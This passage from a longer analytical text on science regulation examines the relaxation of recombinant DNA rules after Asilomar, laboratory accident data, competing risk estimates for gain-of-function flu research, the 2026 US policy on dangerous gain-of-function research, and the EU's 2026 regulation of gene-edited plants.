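Some reassuring evidence already existed. In one test, about 100 billion particles of lambda, a bacterial virus used as a vector, entered a human gut and none appeared in the faeces. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on K-12. They concluded that it did not settle in the human intestine, and that scientists had failed to make it fully pathogenic by adding known disease-causing genes. The US Environmental Protection Agency later used the workshop's proceedings as a primary source for its own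 assessment of the strain (EPA, 2015).

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran a more direct test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the viral DNA would cause an infection. The mice stayed uninfected when the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. When the experimenters inserted two copies end to end into lambda and injected it into mice, some did become infected, though the natural virus was far more infectious. NIH found the results reassuring, but critics saw a new route by which a tumour virus could reach an animal. They also cited the microbiologist Stuart Levy's finding that supposedly disabled strains of *E. coli* survived in people in greater numbers than predicted.

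Opponents of the research sued in May 1977 to block the polyoma experiment, and a court denied them an injunction only in March 1978. The case shows a difficulty with relaxing rules in response to evidence, because anyone who wants to keep the rules strict can try to stop the experiments that might justify loosening them. NIH had also failed to include a revision procedure in the 1976 Guidelines. Its advisory committee began work on a new version in January 1977, and the new rules took effect two years later, after public hearings, legal reviews and 170 letters.

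NIH then relaxed its rules quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the steps. The 1979 rules exempted many experiments. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for much of the work with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research, with some exceptions. David Baltimore, who had helped write the Asilomar statement, and Allan Campbell proposed making the whole code voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

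### Learning, luck or self-interest

The case that regulators relaxed the K-12 rules because of what they had learned is fairly good. The original fear was specific, researchers tested it in ways that could have confirmed it, and the relaxation broadly followed the results. Roy Curtiss, a member of the advisory committee, had supported the original pause but came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless. The exemption was also limited to what the evidence supported. It still does not cover DNA from organisms in Risk Groups 3 and 4, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

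But the people who weighed this evidence mostly wanted the research to go ahead. Only one of the 1976 committee's 14 members, a professor of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine. Another member, Rowe, helped to run the polyoma experiment. Scientists lobbied hard against the 12 bills on DNA research that went before Congress in 1977 and 1978, and none became law. Money mattered more over time, especially after the Supreme Court ruled in June 1980 that inventors could patent engineered organisms. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) explains the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain in political and economic terms. On this view, the science was still unsettled when the controls were relaxed, and commercial competition helps to explain the timing.

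The scientists' stake in the biotechnology industry may have biased them, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about K-12. The polyoma experiments in mice gave direct evidence that didn't depend on the scientists' interests. Their stake is a better reason to doubt the decision to relax the rules where there was less direct evidence, as with some of the other host organisms.

The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. By 1978 American scientists had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA. If none did any harm, and each counts as one independent trial, the record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate of harm above about 1.2 per cent. That is enough to exclude a technique that often makes people ill, but not one that starts an epidemic once in 100,000 experiments. The experience also came largely from a weak strain of *E. coli* that the rules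 favoured, so it does not show what would have happened without them. Some of the scientists who called for the 1974 pause had imagined laboratories using many kinds of *E. coli*, including some that could thrive in the gut.

### What Asilomar left out

Those who think Asilomar worked can point out that scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, resumed under strict conditions, and loosened them as they learned more. No recombinant DNA experiment of the kind they worried about is known to have caused an epidemic. After three years of the resulting disputes, Fredrickson still held that uncertainty about a risk was a compelling reason for caution and that scientists should respond the same way next time.

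The conference dealt with accidents and hardly considered deliberate harm, an omission that lasted. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered whether to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, and decided not to because a 1972 international convention already did. The Soviet Union had signed that convention but was secretly running a large programme to engineer germs for war. No containment level would have helped, since even a BSL-4 laboratory guards against accidents, not deliberate misuse by the people who work there.

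The other complaint is that the public had no part in it. When the committee's chairman told Fredrickson in December 1975 that the rules were finished, Fredrickson said he wanted a public hearing, which dismayed the chairman. The hearing took place in February 1976 and mainly led NIH to add administrative provisions. The government did not add 14 new members to the committee, including six who were not biologists, until the end of 1978.

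These arguments returned at Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025. *Money and murder*, a retrospective on what its subtitle calls the meeting's dark side, notes that people often cite Asilomar as proof that science can regulate itself. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees this idea of self-government by scientists as the meeting's legacy, more than any particular rule, and calls the standard story "near-mythic". This criticism is about more than missing experts. An infection specialist at Asilomar could have told the molecular biologists that they were overestimating a danger. Outsiders might have asked about something other than danger, such as who would own the results, and Stirling would class that disagreement as ambiguity, which better data on K-12 would not have resolved.

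### What the accident record can and cannot show

After fifty years, it should be possible to check whether the levels work. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and online reports and found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died. They attributed 69 per cent of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. They also found 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment.

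The harm from escapes has varied widely. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escape led to 11 cases. Most of the other escapes caused no known human infection. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria, which infected 10,528 people, 34 times the total number of laboratory infections in the review. The average harm in the years before 2019 would have been a very poor predictor of an outbreak this large.

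Some failures fall outside the system of levels because a biosafety committee cannot assign a level to material that nobody knows is there. In 2014, staff clearing out a laboratory on NIH's own campus found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage.

About 81 per cent of the infections (251 cases) involved Risk Group 2 organisms and 13 per cent (39 cases) involved Risk Group 3. These counts don't show whether stricter containment works, because many more people handle Risk Group 2 organisms and the review doesn't give figures for how many. If there are five such workers for every one in Risk Group 3, the infection rate in Risk Group 3 is about 20 per cent lower than in Risk Group 2. If there are 100, it is about 15 times as high.

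Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States and 11 in China, which probably reflects differences in investigation and publication more than in accident rates. A single *Salmonella* outbreak, linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 US states, accounted for 109 cases. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require anyone to report laboratory accidents. Doctors may also fail to recognise an infection as laboratory-acquired when the same disease is circulating outside. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period by three years, to 2024, and reported 712 infections. Most of the increase presumably comes from finding more reports, since laboratories are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in three years. The paper warns that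 most causes are unknown or under-reported.

### NIH's new draft

NIH announced in September 2025 that it would modernise its biosafety rules (NIH, 2025), and published the draft policy in August 2026. Comments closed on 19 October. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the old Guidelines still apply.

The draft's largest change is to the criterion that brings research under the rules. Since 1976 it has been the use of recombinant DNA, so a researcher who adds a gene to a mild bacterium may need approval under the Guidelines, while one who grows natural plague bacteria does not, although other federal rules cover some of that work. The draft would cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) as well as genetically modified organisms, but would drop modified plants. In exchange, a single member of a biosafety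 committee could approve many low-risk experiments that now need the full committee, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). The new criterion seems a clear improvement, since fifty years of experience suggest that the use of recombinant DNA is a poor predictor of danger.

The draft would also improve the accident data. Institutions would have to notify NIH within 24 hours of serious incidents, including any suspected laboratory infection, and post all incident reports on a public website. A new national centre would collect voluntary, confidential reports of near-misses, which NIH could not use to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. Public health laboratories had made a similar request in comments that NIH (2026) summarised, asking NIH to adjust its oversight according to the incident reports it receives.

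NIH could count infections at each biosafety level, but to calculate a rate it would also have to know how much work is done at each level. The draft policy requires institutions to say whether they have a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, but not how many people work there or for how many hours. The policy would also bind only institutions that take NIH money, which leaves out many private companies and most of the world's laboratories, including the factory in Lanzhou.

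## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biosafety levels determine how a laboratory must handle a pathogen. A separate set of US rules determines whether the government will fund an experiment that might produce a pathogen more dangerous than the one the researchers started with. This work is usually called gain-of-function research, although most research that gives an organism a new property is harmless. Officials have rewritten the rules repeatedly since 2012 without agreeing on how likely the research is to start a pandemic, and two well-known estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of about 40 million.

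### From bird flu to a funding pause

The dispute began in 2011, when research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers usually use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about 60 per cent of those with a confirmed infection have died. The groups wanted to learn which mutations might let wild bird flu cause a pandemic, so that health authorities could watch for them. Critics feared that an accident, or somebody copying the published work, might cause a pandemic.

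Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily stopped the work until January 2013, and that the government published new rules for H5N1 and other dangerous agents a month later. A 2012 policy already required special review of some "dual-use" research, meaning work whose results could also help someone do harm. It applied only to experiments that used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might have one of seven results, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to drugs.

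In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. About 18 NIH projects seemed to fit this description. Officials wanted time to assess the risks and benefits and write a better policy.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), two public health researchers who supported the pause, showed how a risk estimate might work. They multiplied the chance that a worker catches a modified flu virus by the chance that the infection spreads around the world and by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

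| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

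A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. The infection rate comes from US laboratories registered to handle especially dangerous agents, which reported four infections at BSL-3 in 2,044 laboratory-years. The chance that an infection spreads worldwide comes from models of how flu spreads, and the share of people infected comes from past pandemics. The high fatality rate is for H5N1, and the low one is for a much weakened version.

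Lipsitch and Inglesby round the answer to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. They also give the deaths in one pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million seems to be a mistake, since their own inputs give about 17 million and their final answer is consistent with a number of that size, not with 2 million. All these figures are averages. In almost every laboratory-year nobody would die, but in a very few, millions would.

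A second record, from an NIH institute, gives higher estimates. Workers there had three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. That rate implies between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker each year.

The highest figure in the table is about 1,100 times the lowest. Nearly all of that difference comes from the fatality rate, which varies by a factor of 60, and the chance of worldwide spread, which varies by a factor of 12. Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge the numbers and listed reasons they might be too high or too low. For example, a virus that spreads between ferrets might spread poorly between people, but the true infection rate at BSL-3 might be higher than estimated because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other biosafety levels.

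### Once in 33 billion years

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that figures for average laboratories did not apply to the Rotterdam laboratory. Staff there handled the viruses through gloves built into airtight cabinets, worked in pairs whenever they handled animals, and were vaccinated against H5N1. Anyone possibly exposed would take an antiviral drug and go into quarantine.

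He started from the same US records but noted that none of the infections involved a virus. He therefore put the chance of infection below one in 70,000 per worker per year, then reduced it for each safeguard. He concluded that, in a laboratory with ten workers, an infection that spread to someone else would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure amounts to a pandemic once in 10,000 years.

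The two estimates per laboratory-year differ about 40-million-fold. The gap is the product of seven factors, and Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly all of them in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Why the chance is lower, according to Fouchier | Factor | Reply by Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded virus infections, and only ten workers | 14 | No infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is still consistent with a rate of 0.15% |
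| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 3 | The recorded infection rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The recorded rate also reflects prompt treatment |
| Treated and vaccinated workers shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if the drugs and vaccine work |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number |
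| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Nobody can know this before the experiment |

The factors of 10, 100 and 100 are rough assumptions. Multiplied together, they account for a factor of 100,000 within the 40 million. Without them, Fouchier's estimate would be once in 330,000 years.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would reduce the spread by a factor of about 9 on average, even if it achieved the full factor of 100 in the other nine. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three accidents in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Staff there sent out material containing anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or bird flu that they wrongly believed was safe. The sending laboratory's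 precautions do not protect workers in the laboratory that receives such material.

The whole argument could also be flawed, a problem Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg raised about very small probabilities. If the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is correct in that case, the annual chance is about one in 10 million, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

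Still, he was right that an average over many kinds of laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and his critics agreed that an impartial assessor should make some allowance for the extra precautions. He also noted that no infections had been recorded in a decade of flu transmission studies, while natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years.

His claim that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably be less dangerous to people is harder to defend, because the work was supposed to reveal which mutations make bird flu dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that he once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In their example, one in four such strains is highly dangerous to people and the rest are mild. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate and still very high, but three out of four warnings based on the mutations would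 alert health authorities to a mild strain.

### What the commissioned assessment added

NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to make an independent assessment for the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016). Casagrande (2016) explains in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the eight-month study measured how the risk changes when researchers use modified flu viruses and coronaviruses instead of natural ones. This comparison can be made without knowing how likely an escape is. If a modified virus is twice as likely as its parent to start a pandemic after escaping, and both escape equally often, the risk doubles. But the comparison cannot show whether the original risk was acceptable.

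Gryphon also estimated absolute risks. As *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises them, accidents in US research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year, and an escaped natural flu virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying the two gives roughly 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from US research. The paper then multiplies the probability by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries. Gryphon's figures are lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's but much closer to them than to Fouchier's. At Fouchier's rate, reaching even Gryphon's low estimate of 0.002 per cent a year would take more than 600,000 laboratories.

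Gryphon Scientific's report ran to about a thousand pages. Klotz had less than a month to comment on it, and *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) examines only the chapter on accidents.

More data could narrow the gap between the estimates but not close it. Even the accident rate, the easiest part, would take a very long time to measure. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird flu modified to spread between mammals. If none of them had an infection, it would take about 107 years to rule out a rate of 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and more than 200,000 years to confirm Fouchier's rate of less than one infection in a million years.

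Researchers could find out how often workers make mistakes, how many infections go unnoticed, and how much less virus people shed after treatment. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) of Gryphon called for more basic research on laboratory safety. But nobody can ethically test how well a new virus spreads among people or how many of them it kills. Accident records also reveal little about theft or sabotage. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, describes such risks as especially difficult, if not impossible, to estimate with confidence.

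### From review to prohibition

In 2017 the government ended its pause on funding without settling how large the risks were. The health department would now review each project reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund it.

A broader policy followed in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) traces it to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The policy had two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research on listed agents. Category 2, which had stricter review, covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It could include an unlisted pathogen if the planned changes might make it dangerous enough. Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller,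 2024).

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research and called for a stricter policy. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research, as set out in its *Implementation Update*. It also paused 40 existing projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal *Science*.

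The new policy, United States Government (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, although the White House released it eight days later. It prohibits federal funding for DGOF research, whereas the policies it replaces, from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, mostly required review. It also prohibits funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", such as China.

### Seven outcomes and one condition

Under the 2026 policy, an experiment is DGOF research if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

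1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
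7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and the loss of trade in an important farm product.

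Potential DGOF research meets the same condition about consequences, but the outcome is less likely. Agencies may fund it only after a new independent body has reviewed it and recommended it as not being DGOF research. The policy does not quantify either probability. Research counts as "potential" only if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. If one reviewer takes "substantial risk" to mean at least 10 per cent and another takes it to mean at least 50 per cent, they would disagree about whether an experiment with a 30 per cent chance of the outcome is prohibited or can go to review.

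The seven outcomes are almost identical to those in the 2012 policy, but the 15 listed agents are gone. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of agents to a focus on the potential consequences of research. The change is a little less abrupt than it sounds, because the 2014 pause and the second category in 2024 already depended partly on expected results. The new approach can cover pathogens that nobody has described yet.

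Without a list, however, the outcomes cover a very wide range of biology. A "biological agent" under the policy can be any microorganism that harms a living thing or spoils food, so an experiment that makes bread mould hardier has the fourth outcome. Most of the outcomes are also comparative. Reviewers can tell whether a microbe has become more transmissible without knowing how often laboratories have accidents, but greater transmissibility alone does not show that the microbe is dangerous. Reviewers must therefore rely almost entirely on the condition about consequences to separate bread mould from bird flu. That condition covers anything that "could" happen, with no minimum probability. The United States Government calls the approach risk-based, but this part of the definition is closer to regulating a hazard.

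According to a footnote in the policy, reviewers should weigh the possible harm against the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines or treatments. The policy does not specify whether a large enough benefit can move an experiment out of the prohibited tier.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

Before applying for federal money, researchers must attest in writing whether their work is DGOF or potential DGOF research. If it might be either, they prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis with a committee of at least five experts at their institution. If an agency is considering the project, they must add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. Moving the work to a safer laboratory is not enough, because the plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. The independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 days for urgent cases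 involving national security or a declared emergency.

The body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. At that maximum rate, a researcher who submitted one false attestation a year would have a 76 per cent chance of at least one audit in five years. Like Hampton's random inspections, the audits could also show how often researchers put their own work in too lax a tier. But the United States Government sets no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing anyone.

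Researchers or institutions that violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and up to five years of new funding for life sciences. The same penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognise and report an unanticipated DGOF result. Researchers who come across one must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government, so a false attestation could lead to a fraud case. Being too cautious carries no comparable penalty, so university lawyers will probably advise researchers to declare anything doubtful or not propose it, which is likely to lead to over-classification.

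### A borderline case: drug-resistant tuberculosis

Suppose a team wants to know which mutations make tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a new antibiotic, so that doctors can test for them. To find out, the team needs to produce resistant bacteria. It is therefore seeking drug resistance, the third outcome, and the project is DGOF research if it could have significant negative societal consequences.

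One reviewer might reasonably think that making tuberculosis resistant to an antibiotic could not do substantial harm to public health. According to 虎嗅网, scientists do not generally expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous epidemic, because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Other antibiotics would also remain if one stopped working. Another reviewer might respond that some strains already resist several drugs and that losing one more could do substantial harm, which is all the policy requires.

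If the first reviewer is right, the project falls outside both tiers and needs no special review, but if the second is right, it is prohibited. On a literal reading, the project can't go in the middle tier, because that tier differs from the prohibited one only in how likely the outcome is, and here the outcome is the purpose of the experiment. A team that was only testing whether the antibiotic works, and might find resistant bacteria by chance, could fall in the middle tier.

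Unsure officials can send the project to the independent body, but its members would face the same disagreement. Better accident data might not resolve this disagreement, which Stirling would call ambiguity, because the reviewers may agree on the probabilities and still differ over how much harm is "significant".

The old list of 15 agents, in the 2012 policy, was quicker to apply. It did not include tuberculosis, so the project would not have needed a dual-use review, but neither would an attempt to make a strain resistant to every known drug. The new definition can cover that experiment, but it may also cover many ordinary ones. NIH has so far been cautious, and about 20 of the 40 projects it paused were on tuberculosis. It has also stopped some antibody studies that do not use pathogens directly, which puzzled scientists.

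### Replies to the policy

Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, argues that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, and that researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate the rest, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). He also welcomes the independent body because agencies will no longer evaluate their own work. Banning a whole category spares officials from choosing between Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers and Fouchier's for every experiment. Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued in 2014 that the money spent on dangerous flu research could fund other flu research at much lower risk. On that view, a ban may sacrifice little even if the danger turns out to be small. But this works only if the banned category is clear and most of the research in it is dangerous.

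ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, calls the difference between dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written" and warns that broad definitions and heavy penalties will weaken the country's preparations for outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). That is a reasonable answer for tuberculosis, but it is less persuasive for a new pandemic virus, where a single failure could be catastrophic and nobody can show that the failure rate is low enough.

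Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, cautiously supported the executive order in 2025, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. He is less sure about the policy that followed, warning in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government wants to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. She also says researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Her objection applies to any rule that relies on expected outcomes, including the 2017 framework, but a wrong prediction matters more when the strict tier is a ban rather than a review.

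Agencies are supposed to clarify the definitions in their guidance. The policy gives them 180 days in one section and 120 in another, so the deadline is either 16 January 2027 or 17 November 2026 if they count from the date on the document. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December 2026. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 must wait for that guidance and for the independent body to begin work, even if they turn out not to be DGOF research.

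## Gene-edited crops in the European Union

A European law that will relax the rules for many gene-edited crops came into force in July 2026, the same month as the new US policy on dangerous pathogen research. Like that policy, it replaces an old proxy for risk. The rules now depend on which technique a breeder used, but from 2028 they will depend mostly on how much of the plant's DNA is different.

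### Technique as the trigger

Breeders can change a plant's genes in several ways besides crossing it with another plant. In mutagenesis, they expose seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and keep the few useful mutants. In transgenesis, they insert a gene from a species that the plant cannot cross with, such as a bacterium. In gene editing, they delete, replace or add DNA at a place they choose, mostly using CRISPR, a tool that scientists described in 2012.

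*Directive 2001/18/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2001) is the main EU law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs). It defines a GMO as any non-human organism with genetic changes that mating and natural recombination would not produce. Its annexes list techniques that produce a GMO, such as inserting recombinant DNA, and techniques that do not, such as in vitro fertilisation. Mutagenesis counts as genetic modification, but the Directive exempts the resulting plants from its rules.

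The developer of any other GMO needs authorisation. It must first assess the risks of that particular plant to health and the environment. It then tests the plant on a gradually larger scale, moving to each new step only if the last results were reassuring. An authority may consent to a sale only once it is satisfied that the plant is safe, and the first consent lasts for a fixed period. The developer must also label the product and monitor its effects, including "unforeseen" ones. The Directive applies the precautionary principle, and the duty to monitor unforeseen effects goes further than most risk-based law because it deals with what Stirling calls ignorance, allowing an authority to make a company look for harms that the authority has not identified.

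The technique decides only whether anyone assesses the plant. What happens after that depends on the plant itself.

### The 2018 ruling

In 2015 a French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight associations went to court to bring mutagenesis under the GMO rules. They also wanted a ban on herbicide-tolerant rapeseed produced by mutagenesis. They argued that weeds might acquire the tolerance and that farmers would then spray more. The French government answered that this risk came from the way farmers grew the crop, and that the mutations made by gene editing were similar to spontaneous ones. France's highest administrative court asked the EU's judges whether the exemption for mutagenesis covered techniques that had appeared since 2001.

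The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), decided that the exemption did not cover gene editing. It covered only techniques that breeders had long used for various purposes and that had "a long safety record". The judges took this condition from the Directive's preamble. The court's Advocate General had seen no link between that passage and the exemption, according to Inf'OGM, a French news service on GMOs, although the Commission's first proposal, in 1988, had already left out techniques with a safety record.

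The judges had no estimate of the risk. They noted that nobody had established the risks of the new techniques with certainty, that editing could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and that breeders could now produce new varieties much faster and in much greater numbers. They concluded that the risks "might" therefore resemble those of transgenesis. The argument from numbers is stronger. If each edited plant is as safe as a plant mutated by radiation, but breeders release ten times as many, they should expect ten times as many harmful ones. The argument from effects is weaker because random mutagenesis, which had produced herbicide-tolerant rapeseed, can have some of the same effects.

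Under the ruling, when a technique's risk is unknown, its regulatory tier depends on its track record. A new technique has no track record, so it starts in the strict tier, where few developers will grow enough plants in Europe to establish one.

### Process and product

Lawyers call this process-based regulation, because whether the rules apply depends on how the plant was made. Canada uses product-based regulation, which depends on the plant's properties, so it assesses plants with novel traits even if breeders produced them by ordinary crossing.

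The process-based approach can look absurd to a geneticist. According to *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024), a single maize plant acquires 20 to 30 spontaneous mutations, and random mutagenesis produces 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. After the 2018 ruling, a breeder needed an authorisation for one deliberate change but not for 20,000 random changes made by an older method. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who was growing edited cabbage, photographed it before and after the ruling and pointed out that it was the same plant.

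Regulating by process still has an advantage. A product-based law covers only the worrying properties that someone thought of beforehand. A process-based law can cover a plant with a dangerous property that nobody suspected, although it also covers many harmless plants. It can miss a known danger when the plant was bred by an exempt method. For example, weeds can acquire herbicide tolerance from rapeseed whether the breeder used CRISPR or radiation, which is exempt.

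### The new Regulation

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1388, *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), after the Commission found in a study that the old requirements were disproportionate for some edited plants, given what scientists already knew about their safety. The old requirements were also hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. Inspectors largely had to rely on what the developer told them.

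The Regulation covers "NGT plants", which breeders make with certain new genomic techniques. These include targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the "gene pool" of species that breeders can cross with the plant, if necessary with laboratory help. The finished plant cannot contain DNA from outside that pool, so transgenic plants stay under the old rules. Edited animals, fungi and microorganisms do too, because lawmakers thought scientists knew less about them.

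An NGT plant belongs to category 1 (NGT-1) if it meets all of these conditions:

- A new stretch of DNA written by targeted mutagenesis is no more than 20 nucleotides (DNA letters) long. Deletions can be any length.
- No protein-coding sequence has more than three such changes, leaving aside those in introns and regulatory sequences, which do not themselves code for protein.
- DNA from the gene pool can be any length but must be continuous. It must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool. The same applies when a breeder flips or moves a piece of the plant's own DNA.
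- There are no more than 20 changes in total per monoploid genome, which is one complete set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets and maize has two, so wheat gets three times the allowance.
- The developer does not intend the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance.

All other NGT plants belong to category 2 (NGT-2). The last condition came from the European Parliament, as reported in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

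| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release or sale | A check that the plant meets the conditions | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Monitoring by the developer | None under GMO law | Required, but an authority can waive it |
| Label | On seed and other breeding material only | On the product, as a GMO |
| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| National bans on growing it | Not under GMO law | Allowed |

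The check for NGT-1 status is short. A company that wants to sell a product sends the plant's DNA data to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which has 30 working days to state whether the plant qualifies. The Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision. For a field trial, a national authority checks the plant, and other governments have 20 days to object. The Regulation's preamble describes these checks as technical work that "does not involve any risk assessment". Offspring that breeders produce by ordinary crossing keep the status without a new check.

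The Regulation applies from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the detailed evidence requirements for early 2028.

### Two tomatoes

Suppose a breeder makes a tomato resistant to mildew by deleting 400 nucleotides from a gene that the fungus exploits and replacing two single nucleotides in another gene. The tomato is NGT-1 because it has only three changes, none inserts or substitutes more than 20 nucleotides, and mildew resistance is not an excluded trait.

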